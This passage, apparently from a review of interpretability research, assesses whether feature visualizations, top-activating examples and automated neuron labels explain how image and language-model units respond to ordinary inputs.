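Colin and colleagues started from 559 photographs, each from a different broad category, and for each photograph chose the three features that mattered most to the network's prediction. A feature can matter to a prediction without being near its maximum activation, so this test reflects the inputs a network normally handles better than a test with extreme queries does. However, participants had to predict where in the photograph the feature fires, not how strongly.

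## Whether optimized inputs show what causes responses to natural images

The forced-choice experiments did not settle whether optimized inputs separate the causes of a response from whatever merely accompanies them. Someone who knows what causes a unit's response to a photograph should be able to predict how the response changes when part of the photograph is removed.

### Covering part of a photograph

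Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues based an experiment on this idea in 2021, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that activate a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and made two copies of each, each with a square patch covering a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, covering the head should lower its activation far more than covering the grass.

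Each patch measured 90 by 90 pixels, which is 40% of the image's width and 16% of its area. The researchers tried every position, then placed the patch where it left the activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. They also checked that the patches didn't completely change how the network classified the photographs. For 97.8% of the images, the network's five most likely categories before and after covering had at least one in common.

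The experiment used 18 randomly chosen units, two from each of nine layers. Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine optimized images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*
- nine strongly activating photographs
- five photographs and four optimized images
- nine photographs, blurred everywhere except in the patch that matters most to the unit
- no reference images

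In each condition, fifty crowd workers completed 18 main trials each. Their data counted only if they passed five checks, such as getting at least two of three obvious trials right. The two first authors also completed all five conditions to estimate the best performance one could expect.

Participants were right 60% of the time without references, about 67% of the time with optimized images, and 66% to 67% of the time with the other three kinds of reference. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so optimized images could be about five points better or worse than photographs, but the data don't suggest the clear advantage that their defenders would expect. The two experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so the crowd workers' carelessness doesn't explain the result.

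The same team repeated the older forced-choice test online, with 130 people per condition. Participants were right 84% of the time with photographs and 65% with optimized images. This 19-point lead vanished in the occlusion task, where both query images come from the same photograph and resemblance to the references is much less useful. That fits the suspicion that resemblance produced much of the photographs' advantage. It also means photographs were no better than optimized images at showing causes. Even the blurred photographs, which mark the important region, didn't help more.

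### What people can guess without knowing the unit

Participants without references still did better than chance, so the covered photographs themselves must contain clues. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested simple rules that ignore the unit. Choosing the copy whose patch hides less of the main object gave 63% correct answers, and choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as plain sky, gave the same result.

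Three authors applied the object rule, each judging every trial separately. Their majority vote reached 70% accuracy, more than the crowd workers achieved with any references. About a third of the trials had no clear main object, and coin flips settled those.

Accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference. Participants did well in every condition on one unit in a late layer, which seems to respond to yellow and black, but fell below chance on one in an early layer. They also tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation. With only 18 units, a different sample could have shifted all the averages. Participants who saw optimized images agreed relatively little with one another, which suggests that they interpreted the same images in different ways.

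The size of the patches is a more serious limitation. For the unit whose photographs suggest baseballs and whose optimized image suggests stripes, a patch that hides the stripes also hides much of the ball, so people will choose the same copy whether they think the unit responds to stripes or to baseballs. The task therefore tests whether people can locate the cause, but hardly tests whether they can tell which property of an object matters, which optimized images are supposed to be especially good at showing. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed size and shape limits how precisely a patch can cover the relevant part. A sharper test would remove the stripes and leave the ball. The query photographs also came from the 20 that activate each unit most, so the results don't show what causes moderate responses.

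### MACO and its human study

A defender could also blame the method used to make the images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that this method works badly on newer networks. On a vision transformer, it produced images with far more energy in fine detail than photographs have. They didn't observe this for older networks.

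Their alternative, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall. MACO works as follows:

1. Measure the magnitude of every wave in a large set of photographs and take the averages. These stay fixed from then on.
2. Choose starting phases and add up the waves to get an image.
3. Add a little random noise and crop the image at random, so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.
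4. Compute how the unit's activation would change with each phase, and adjust only the phases.
5. Repeat for 256 steps.

In symbols, with $\mathcal F^{-1}$ for the step that adds up the waves and $\tau$ for the random noise and cropping, MACO looks for

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb E_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

The optimization can shift the waves that make up the image relative to one another, but it can't make the fine ones stronger than they are in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues chose this constraint because people recognize objects mainly by phase, the relative positions of the waves. The constraint also removes the need to tune the strength of a penalty.

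Because of this constraint, MACO can't produce unusually strong fine stripes, even though a unit might respond to them. Fel and colleagues concede that an informative image may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images. They also found a conflict between realism and activation. For one vision transformer, leaving out both the noise and the cropping raised the average class score from about 5 to 12 but made the images less like photographs of the class.

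They then ran their own occlusion study with 191 people, excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. The remaining 174 had seen images from the 2017 method, MACO images, MACO images with the unimportant areas faded out, or no reference images. Each person judged 57 covered photographs, one for each combination of 19 class units and three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer).

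With plain MACO images, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high as with no references, and with the faded version they were twice as high as with no references. If people without references were right 60% of the time, for example, odds 2.5 times as high would mean being right 79% of the time. People also did significantly better with either version than with the 2017 images, which had no significant advantage over no references.

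Fel and colleagues first tried the 2021 design in a pilot with 42 people. In that design, the second patch goes wherever it reduces the activation least. It often landed on the background, and even people without references were right 83% of the time. For the main study, the team therefore put the second patch on another object or on a different part of the same object. References should be more useful in this version, because people have to know which object or part affects the activation more.

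The units were also easier to identify. The study used only class units, for categories such as broccoli, peacock and cowboy boot. Anyone who recognizes broccoli in the optimized images knows to choose the copy where the broccoli is still visible, and seeing the word "broccoli" instead of the images might have helped just as much. The 2021 study tested only units inside a network, which have no such names.

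With MACO, it seems that optimized images can help people with newer networks after all, at least for class units. But nobody in the study saw photographs as references, so it can't show that optimized images reveal causes better than photographs do.

### Following images through the network

In human studies, people may misread a good image. Geirhos and colleagues instead compared how the network internally processes optimized images and photographs. They first showed that a unit can respond to the two for entirely different reasons.

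They trained a small classifier to tell photographs from optimized images, including the unfinished images that appear during gradient ascent. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time. They then built a new unit that copies a feather unit when the classifier detects a photograph and a donut unit otherwise. Gradient ascent on the new unit produces a donut. The donut does cause the unit's response to optimized images, but it doesn't explain the response to photographs, where the unit responds to feathers. When they rewired every class unit of InceptionV1 in a similar way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

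Someone has to build such a circuit on purpose, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in an ordinary network by comparing its activations for optimized and natural images, layer by layer. If an optimized cat image activates the cat unit for the same reasons as photographs of cats do, it should also activate many of the same units in earlier layers.

For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce, and averaged it over three kinds of pair. Let $S_{\text{same}}$ be the average for two photographs of the same class, $S_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes, and $S_{\text{opt}}$ for a photograph and an optimized image of the same class. The normalized similarity is

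$$N=\frac{S_{\text{opt}}-S_{\text{diff}}}{S_{\text{same}}-S_{\text{diff}}}.$$

$N$ is 1 if an optimized cat image resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and 0 if it resembles a cat photograph no more than a pizza photograph does. If the three averages were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, for example, $N$ would be 0.2.

Geirhos and colleagues applied this to ten random class units of InceptionV1, with ten optimized images for each. $N$ stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. They conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

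This is good evidence against assuming that an optimized image and a photograph activate a unit in the same way, but it doesn't prove that the optimized image shows the wrong cause. The correlation counts every number in a layer equally, including those that make no difference to the class unit. Photographs of cats may also share sofas and carpets, which add to their similarity. An image that perfectly showed what causes the response, and nothing else, would lack these and score below 1. These reasons don't explain as easily the values near 0 in the middle layers, where one would expect at least some parts of a cat to register.

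Results from the earliest layers are less informative. If photographs of the same class are hardly more alike there than photographs of different classes, the denominator of $N$ is tiny, and small errors have a large effect. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the difference was below 0.01, but layers just above that limit can still have this problem. The rise in the last layers isn't strong evidence in favor of optimized images either, because an image optimized to activate the class unit has to make the layers just before it produce something the unit responds to. As Geirhos and colleagues note, similar activations in late layers may still come from different paths. They also tested only the class units of one network, with one method of making images.

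They say that a reliable method must pass this check, but that passing doesn't establish reliability. They also recommend always combining optimized images with other evidence, including dataset samples. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) compares the two for one dictionary feature of a diffusion model, which generates images in many small steps. Both the optimized images and the dataset examples showed human figures at two of the three steps where the feature was most active, but optimization at the third gave only plain images. Such agreement makes it less likely that the optimized images result from a quirk of the network, though it doesn't show which aspect of a human figure activates the feature.

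### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method that does pass a version of the layer check. It starts the ascent from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximizes

$$f(x)-\lambda\,\|a_\ell(x)-a_\ell(x_0)\|,$$

where $a_\ell$ stands for the activations in an early layer. The second term keeps the network's early response close to its response to the original photograph. Averaged over all layers, the resulting images correlated more strongly with photographs of the target class than those photographs did with one another.

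That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network will tend to process an image like a natural one if the image starts as a photograph and has to keep activations close to the photograph's. An unedited photograph would pass too. The method can also add features that played no part in the network's response to the original photograph. When the researchers applied it to a photograph of an iguana and the class unit for school buses, it added bus-like features, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the iguana. They therefore hide changes in regions that a separate attribution method rates as unimportant.

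*Feature Accentuation* also tests its method on people, using photographs that activate a unit strongly but that the network represents differently from the unit's top photographs. Participants had to pick which of two photographs similar to the original also activates the unit strongly. They were right 58.4% of the time with the accentuated image, 55.9% with the unit's top photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for its method (p = 0.021), but with standard errors of about 5 points on each average, a lead of 2.5 points over photographs is weak evidence. Using the method on such photographs is still promising, because a unit's top photographs may not show why it responds to an unusual image.

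### Matching natural activations

VITAL targets the problem that the layer check revealed by matching the activations of real images instead of maximizing a unit's activation. In the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, VITAL's images of five dog breeds fell in the middle of the clusters formed by real photographs of those breeds, while images from the 2017 method all landed on a single point far from every cluster.

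Görgün and colleagues also had CLIP classify their images for class units of other networks. The table gives the percentage that CLIP assigned to the right category:

| Network | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 66 | 64 | 7 | 3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 71 | 59 | 9 | 5 |
| ViT-L-16 | 65 | 68 | 4 | 2 |
| ViT-L-32 | 66 | 56 | 18 | 10 |

For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognized VITAL's images slightly more often than real photographs. The CLIP recognition score therefore measures how typical an image looks, not how well it shows what causes a response.

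This difference is especially large for class units in VITAL. For these units, VITAL produces an image whose activations in the layers before the class unit match those of 50 random photographs of the category. The standard version doesn't use the class unit's own weights, so if the unit for mushrooms had learned to respond to moss, VITAL would still produce a mushroom. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance scores, which do depend on the class unit, the image for "agaric" showed only the mushroom's cap and the color of its spore print. They describe this as a trade-off between images that people understand easily and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning.

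VITAL does use these scores for units inside a network. For 90 such units in ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues compared the activations from VITAL's images with those from each unit's top 50 photographs. A randomly chosen synthetic image activated the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph from this set about 56% of the time with VITAL, 31% with the 2017 method and 26% with MACO. Oddly, images from the 2017 method and MACO, which are both designed to maximize activation, usually activated units less strongly than the top photographs did. The two methods may have been poorly tuned for this network, which would make VITAL's lead look larger than it is.

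The scores for MACO also differ a lot between papers. Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of the MACO images they made for a ResNet. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet-50 itself recognized only 29% of the MACO images made for it. The two teams used different settings and versions of the network, so neither figure is strong evidence about the method in general.

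VITAL also has an occlusion study, with 42 participants, four class units and nine units inside ResNet-50:

| References | Class units | Units inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| 2017 method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

These percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the class units and 126 for the others. If so, VITAL's lead over MACO is three answers for the class units and eight for the others, which could be chance. The scores are also much higher than in 2021, even for the 2017 method, so the trials were probably easier. The study had no group without references, and in the pilot for MACO such a group reached 83%. It also didn't include photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether matching natural activations helps people more than looking at natural images.

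In 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed generating a whole range of images for a dictionary feature instead of a single best one. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image among natural images and $s(x)$ the feature's activation. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model to draw images from the distribution

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly to favor high activations and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, in the sense of having the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from them. A strict cutoff, such as keeping only the top photographs, departs further from natural images and can give quite different examples when the cutoff moves slightly.

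Suppose 90% of images activate a feature at 0, 9% at 1 and 1% at 2. If $e^\beta = 10$, the three groups make up about 32%, 32% and 36% of the new distribution. It contains enough strong activations to study and still includes moderate ones, so it comes closer to showing ordinary behavior than any set of extreme examples does.

However, the formula doesn't separate what causes the activation from what merely appears alongside the cause. It multiplies the probability of all images with the same activation by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. If nine in ten natural images that activate a stripe feature at 2 show baseballs, nine in ten of the generated images at that level will show baseballs too.

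## How far the extremes carry in image models

Someone who has learned from nine photographs what a unit detects should be able to recognize it in a photograph that activates the unit less strongly. People answer about 80% of forced-choice trials correctly when the query images come from the two ends of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with queries from closer to the middle to find out how quickly this accuracy falls.

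### Queries from lower down

They used two networks with the same basic design: ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, which learned from captioned images instead of labeled ones. The reference images still came from the extremes. Only the queries changed:

| Condition | Strong query | Weak query | Chance of such a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | top 0.016% | bottom 0.016% | 1 in 20 million |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 1st percentile | 1 in 5,000 |
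| Hard | 95th percentile | 5th percentile | 1 in 200 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 15th percentile | 1 in 22 |

The last column gives the chance that, of two random photographs, one ranks at least as high as the strong query and the other at least as low as the weak one. Even the "very hard" pairs are unusually far apart in rank.

A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more strongly than almost all others do. Yet with queries at that level, accuracy was already close to chance with optimized images and far lower than in the easy condition with photographs. With photographs, it kept falling as the queries moved to lower percentiles. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test optimized images with lower queries, because people had done fairly badly with them even in the easy condition.

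Accuracy fell for almost every unit, but the size of the fall had little to do with how well people had done in the easy condition. A unit that nearly everyone reads correctly at the top can be hard to read slightly lower down. This limits what one can conclude from the automatic scores for 70 million units, which estimate how people would do with extreme queries. (Through an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every level of difficulty, but the decline was just as rapid for those 63.)

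Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for a statistic that predicts which units people understand, using the scores from the easy condition. Neither how rarely a unit fired nor how concentrated its response was in one part of the image predicted those scores reliably. Rarity was a plausible predictor because a unit that rarely fires might respond to something specific and so be easier to understand.

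### Whether the harder trials are fair

Zimmermann and colleagues say that the distributions of activations have only one hump, so they expect the lower queries to reflect the same kind of behavior as the references. If a unit's histogram had a separate bump of very strong activations, the references might come from that bump and the queries from another, and the two groups might show different things. The harder trials would then arguably be unfair, because participants would have to judge photographs that the references were never meant to explain.

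They checked this on 15 units of GoogLeNet, not on the two networks in the experiment. A single hump also doesn't prove that a unit has a single kind of behavior. A unit might respond to two equally common subjects, with its activations for each forming a bell curve of the same width. The two curves would merge into one hump if their averages were no more than two standard deviations apart.

Even if the objection is right, it doesn't help a researcher learn a unit's ordinary behavior from its extremes. If photographs at the 95th percentile do show something else, the references did not show it to the participants, and a researcher who looks only at the top nine will be misled as badly as they were.

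A less damaging explanation is that the lower photographs contain the same feature in a weaker form. The idealized curve detector from earlier reaches only about a fifth of its maximum at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level might contain one small curve in a corner, which people could miss even if they understood the unit perfectly. Telling a weaker form of the feature from a different feature requires looking at the lower photographs, because the accuracies are consistent with both.

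### How much of a unit's effect comes from the top

Moderate activations would be less important if the rest of the network made little use of them. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng switched off each channel of ResNet-50 in turn by setting its activations to zero, and measured how the network's output changed on 50,000 photographs. They defined the channel's impact on a photograph $x$ as

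$$I(x)=\frac{\Delta\mathrm{Acc}(x)-\Delta L(x)}{2}.$$

$\Delta\mathrm{Acc}$ is the difference the channel makes to whether the network classifies $x$ correctly, as a fraction of all correct answers. $\Delta L$ is the difference it makes to the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, as a fraction of the total loss. They then added up the sizes of these impacts, ignoring their signs, and calculated what share came from the photographs that activated the channel most:

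| Photographs included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

In the first layer, a photograph that strongly activates a unit matters hardly more than any other. In the last layers, each of the top 100 photographs matters about ten times as much as the average one, but together they account for only 2% of the impact because there are so few of them.

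Replacing activations with zero probably makes the impact look more evenly spread across photographs than it is. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 on 99 photographs and 5 on one more, and that its impact is proportional to how much the researcher changes the activation. Setting the channel to zero gives the one strong photograph 5/104 of the impact, or about 5%. Setting it to its average of 1.04 instead gives that photograph half. The second calculation better reflects what the channel contributes, because an activation that is nearly always 1 carries little information about the photograph. It isn't clear how much this affects the figures for ResNet-50, but 1.5% probably underestimates how much of the information the top 100 photographs carry.

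### Descriptions fitted to the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x).$$

$P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in the photograph. It comes either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. A fitting procedure chooses up to ten concepts and their weights so that $s(x)$ matches the unit's activation as closely as possible across all the training photographs, not just those that activate it most.

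For neuron 136 in the last group of layers, the description begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Oikarinen and Weng also divided the neuron's activations into eight equal steps and charted what the photographs at each step showed. Photographs of snow and skiing produced the strongest activations, while those of dogs and similar animals produced lower ones. Methods that use only the strongest activations missed the dogs. Dogs and snow appear together in pictures of sled dogs, but someone who had seen only skiers and snowmobiles would have little reason to predict a response to dogs. Neuron 140 responded mostly to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different activation levels.

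In a test of the descriptions, a different SigLIP model used each one to predict activations on 10,000 new photographs. For ResNet-50, predictions from the weighted sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for *CLIP-Dissect*, which uses the top 100 photographs, and 0.09 for MILAN, which puts the top 15 into words. The results varied between networks, but the weighted sums always did better. For a large vision transformer, ViT-L/32, they reached 0.22, compared with 0.05 for *CLIP-Dissect*.

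This result supports the view that descriptions based on a neuron's highest activations predict its ordinary activations badly. But part of the new method's advantage may come from its longer descriptions, since it gave each neuron up to ten concepts while the older methods gave one label. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using the whole range of activations.

The new descriptions also leave most of the behavior unexplained, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's output. A perfect prediction would score 1, and always predicting the average would score 0. The weighted sums scored 0.07, and the best older method scored 0.02.

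### A separate description for each range

A weighted sum gives each concept a fixed contribution to the activation. One can also describe each range of activations separately, without assuming any connection between them. This approach builds on a method by Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, who describe a unit with a logical formula over concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". Their formulas covered only the highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to the whole range:

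1. Take a set of pictures in which people have labeled the objects pixel by pixel. Record the unit's activation at each position, and stretch the resulting grid to the size of the picture.
2. Sort all activations above zero into five ranges with an algorithm that groups similar values.
3. For each range, mark the pixels where the activation falls within it.
4. Search for the formula of up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, whose labeled pixels best match the marked ones.

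The measure of a match is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

In the last layer of a ResNet-18, neuron 455 responded to streets, and the formulas described increasingly specific street scenes as the activation rose. This is close to the gradual falloff that people tend to imagine when they look at a unit's top images. But the formulas for neuron 368 described a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different activation ranges, so someone could infer almost nothing about the others from the top range.

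The weakest activations often matched nothing in particular. In the lowest range, 93% of the units examined had a generic formula such as "black OR blue OR grey", and 37% did in the next range up. Untrained networks produced the same kinds of formula in every range, so the search seems to return these when there is nothing to find. Generic formulas were almost absent from the top three ranges. Explaining units like these therefore requires looking well below their highest activations, but perhaps not at their lowest.

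La Rosa and colleagues judged by eye that about 85% of units respond to unrelated concepts in at least one of five activation ranges. Mu and Andreas had found unrelated concepts at the highest activations in 31% of units. This difference could arise even if lower ranges are no more mixed than the top one, because a unit has more chances to show unrelated concepts in five ranges than in one. If each range had an independent 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, 84% of units would have at least one mixed range. For the remaining 15% or so of units in La Rosa and colleagues' study, the subject at the highest activations was a fair guide to the subject in the other ranges.

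Two weaknesses of the method make these results less certain. The formulas fit poorly, with an average match of only 0.09 out of 1 in the highest range. Stretching the grid also creates activations that the unit never had. If neighboring positions have activations of 8 and 0, the stretched version passes through 6, 4 and 2 between them, so a ring of pixels around every peak lands in the middle ranges. Consistent with this, La Rosa and colleagues found that lower ranges tended to cover the surroundings of the object that the higher ranges covered. Some formulas for the middle ranges may therefore describe what stands next to an object, rather than what activates the unit moderately.

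The formulas also depend on which concepts people have labeled. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced the human labels with a model that marks the pixels of any concept a user names, and kept the five ranges. On the same pictures, the two versions' formulas shared 86% of their concepts in the lowest range but only 56% in the highest. Agreement in the lowest range means little, since the search tends to return the same generic formulas there. But the disagreement in the highest range shows that even the activations researchers usually rely on don't determine what to call a unit's subject. Sometimes the two versions used different names for nearly the same object, such as "CD player" and "video player". In other cases, neither list of concepts contained the right one. Neuron 1 seemed to respond to shop windows, but its formula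 contained brand names until La Rosa and Gilpin added "shop" and "window shop" to the list.

The new version is most useful for specialized networks. For a network that identifies bird species, 100 participants rated how many of the concepts in the formulas were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The average rating was 4.3 when the concepts came from a list about birds and 1.5 when they came from human labels for everyday scenes. Participants didn't have to predict any activations, so it is unclear whether five formulas would help people in the harder forced-choice trials.

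### Images that excite and suppress a unit at once

Much of a unit's ordinary behavior is not firing, and the images that activate it most can't show what keeps it silent. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a banana unit that has to avoid responding to ducks' bills. It might do so by subtracting from its activation whenever a bill is present. Its top photographs would show bananas and no ducks, so they wouldn't reveal the subtraction.

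Hamblin and colleagues have two objections to the obvious remedy of looking at the images with the lowest activations, as several of the human experiments did. First, many networks apply a ReLU after the unit, which turns activations of −200 and −1 both into zero, so they have the same effect on later layers. Training therefore doesn't push the activation for any particular image to be extremely negative. Second, the images with the lowest activations often have no visible connection with those with the highest. In the first layer of InceptionV1, they look roughly like the highest images with the colors reversed, but in late layers the pairing seems arbitrary.

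One experiment tested 48 people on 15 features from each of three layers. Each feature was a direction in a layer's activations found by a clustering algorithm, not a single neuron. Participants saw six images that strongly activated a feature, then picked from nine new images the one that activated it most and the one that activated it least. They identified the most activating image well in all three layers, but were significantly better at identifying the least activating one in the first layer than in the middle and late layers. Seeing what excites a feature therefore gave people limited help in predicting what suppresses it, at least beyond the early layers.

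Hamblin and colleagues suggest looking instead at *maximally tense images*, which strongly excite and strongly suppress a unit at the same time. To find them, they estimate how much each number $h_i$ in an earlier layer contributes to the unit's activation $f$ before the ReLU step:

$$S_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}.$$

Let $E^+$ be the sum of the positive contributions and $E^-$ the total size of the negative ones. In most layers of the tested networks, $E^+-E^-$ was very nearly proportional to $f$. A blank wall might give the banana unit $E^+=0$ and $E^-=0$, while a duck's bill might give it $E^+=50$ and $E^-=52$. The unit stays inactive in both cases, but only the bill would activate it if the negative contributions were removed. Images like the bill typically have activations near zero, so searching either end of the ranking would miss them.

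For the curve detector 3b:379, some tense images contained a curve of the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another. In others, the same spot both excited and suppressed the unit, which is harder to interpret.

The method becomes less reliable in deeper layers. A network can store more features than it has units by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. An unrelated feature may excite a unit by accident, and negative weights must then cancel the effect. An image with that feature looks tense even though its content has nothing to do with the unit. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks they trained. In deep layers of InceptionV1, they also found that the same images were often tense for many different units, as superposition would predict. Some images were among the 100 most tense for at least 15 of 20 features.

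### Units that respond to an absence

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse and colleagues say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. They defend using the inputs that activate a unit least, but only alongside those that activate it most, and they test the least-activating inputs by editing photographs. For each channel in the last layer of a network, they took the 100 photographs that activated the channel most and pasted a small square into a random corner of each. The square came either from a random image or from one of the image patches that activated the channel least.

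| Average activation | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| With a random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| With a least activating patch | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of the 768 neurons tested in a vision transformer. Pasting such a patch into a strongly activating photograph creates an image whose parts have opposing effects on the unit.

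These numbers may overstate how much suppression matters to the network. For ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues averaged each channel over the whole image before any ReLU. A very negative value in one corner therefore lowers the average even if the channel's response to the rest of the image doesn't change. A later ReLU can discard some of that difference.

Hesse and colleagues' experiment on the network's predictions is more informative. They took photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, found the channel that mattered most to each prediction, and pasted eight of that channel's least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch that shows another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they prevented any neuron's activation from rising, so the patches could only suppress activations, predictions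 changed in 8.2% of cases, against 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone does influence predictions, but far less than the unrestricted patches did.

In several channels, the concepts that excited and suppressed the activation came from similar categories. For example, one channel that helps to identify Border Collies responded less when the image contained parts of a Leonberger, another breed of dog. The evidence for this pattern is a handful of examples, and the researchers hand-picked three of eight patches for each illustration.

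Descriptions fitted to the whole range don't necessarily reveal suppression either. For networks with ReLU, Oikarinen and Weng used activations taken after the ReLU, where inputs that suppress a unit and inputs that merely fail to activate it both give zero. The formulas of Mu and Andreas can contain NOT, but this only means that the unit's activations and the concept rarely occupy the same pixels. When Hesse and colleagues pasted patches showing the negated concepts into images, the activation fell no more than it did with random patches.

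Missing this kind of dependence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and put a colored patch in every benign training photograph. They applied a standard correction that penalizes the network during training for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. In later tests, the network correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a colored patch, because it had still learned to treat the patch as evidence against malignancy. A correction that also penalized this use of the patch raised the figure to 43%. None of the malignant training photographs contained a patch, so examining the ones that activated the "malignant" unit most would not have revealed the problem.

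## How far the extremes carry in language models

With images, a person usually has to look at a unit's top examples and form an impression. With text, a language model can describe what a unit's top passages have in common, then use that description to predict the unit's activations on other text. Researchers score the description, or label, by comparing the predictions with the real activations. Whether the score reflects the unit's ordinary behavior depends on which passages they use to write the label and which they use to test it.

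### How a unit gets its label

The usual procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who labeled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) go through the method in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*:

1. Run 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activations.
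2. Take examples from the 20 passages that activate the neuron most, and show them to GPT-4 together with the activation on each token. GPT-4 writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some text for evaluation. It now acts as a simulator and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the real ones $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

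$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the predictions match the activations perfectly apart from scale, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A stricter test puts the predicted activations back into GPT-2 XL and measures how much its output changes. This takes far more computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

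They also found that GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from top passages than from random ones. They scored the descriptions on random passages, which come closest to ordinary text. But most neurons rarely fire, so a small random sample may contain no strong activations. They therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, measured on a mix of a neuron's top passages and random ones.

Atkinson and Feucht reported that scores on random passages were generally quite low and fell further in deeper layers. The top-and-random scores were higher, but the average for layer 10 was only 0.147. Chen reanalyzed 400 of the neurons and found an average of 0.160, a correlation that accounts for less than 3% of the variation in activation. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a label that scored at least 0.8. It said these labels accounted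 for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower achievement than predicting its ordinary behavior.

Part of the problem was the choice of single neurons as the units to describe. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions (weighted sums of its neurons) that GPT-4 could describe well. They alternated between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the label. These directions had an average score of 0.718 on top-and-random passages, higher than about 98.5% of the original neurons.

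### One label, two scores

Mixing in top passages can change a score greatly. Suppose, for simplicity, that each passage has a single activation, and that a neuron's activation is 10 on passages about chess, 4 on recipes and 0 on everything else. Chess makes up 0.1% of passages and recipes 5%. The top passages are all about chess, so GPT-4 writes "chess" as the explanation, and the simulator predicts 10 for chess and 0 for everything else.

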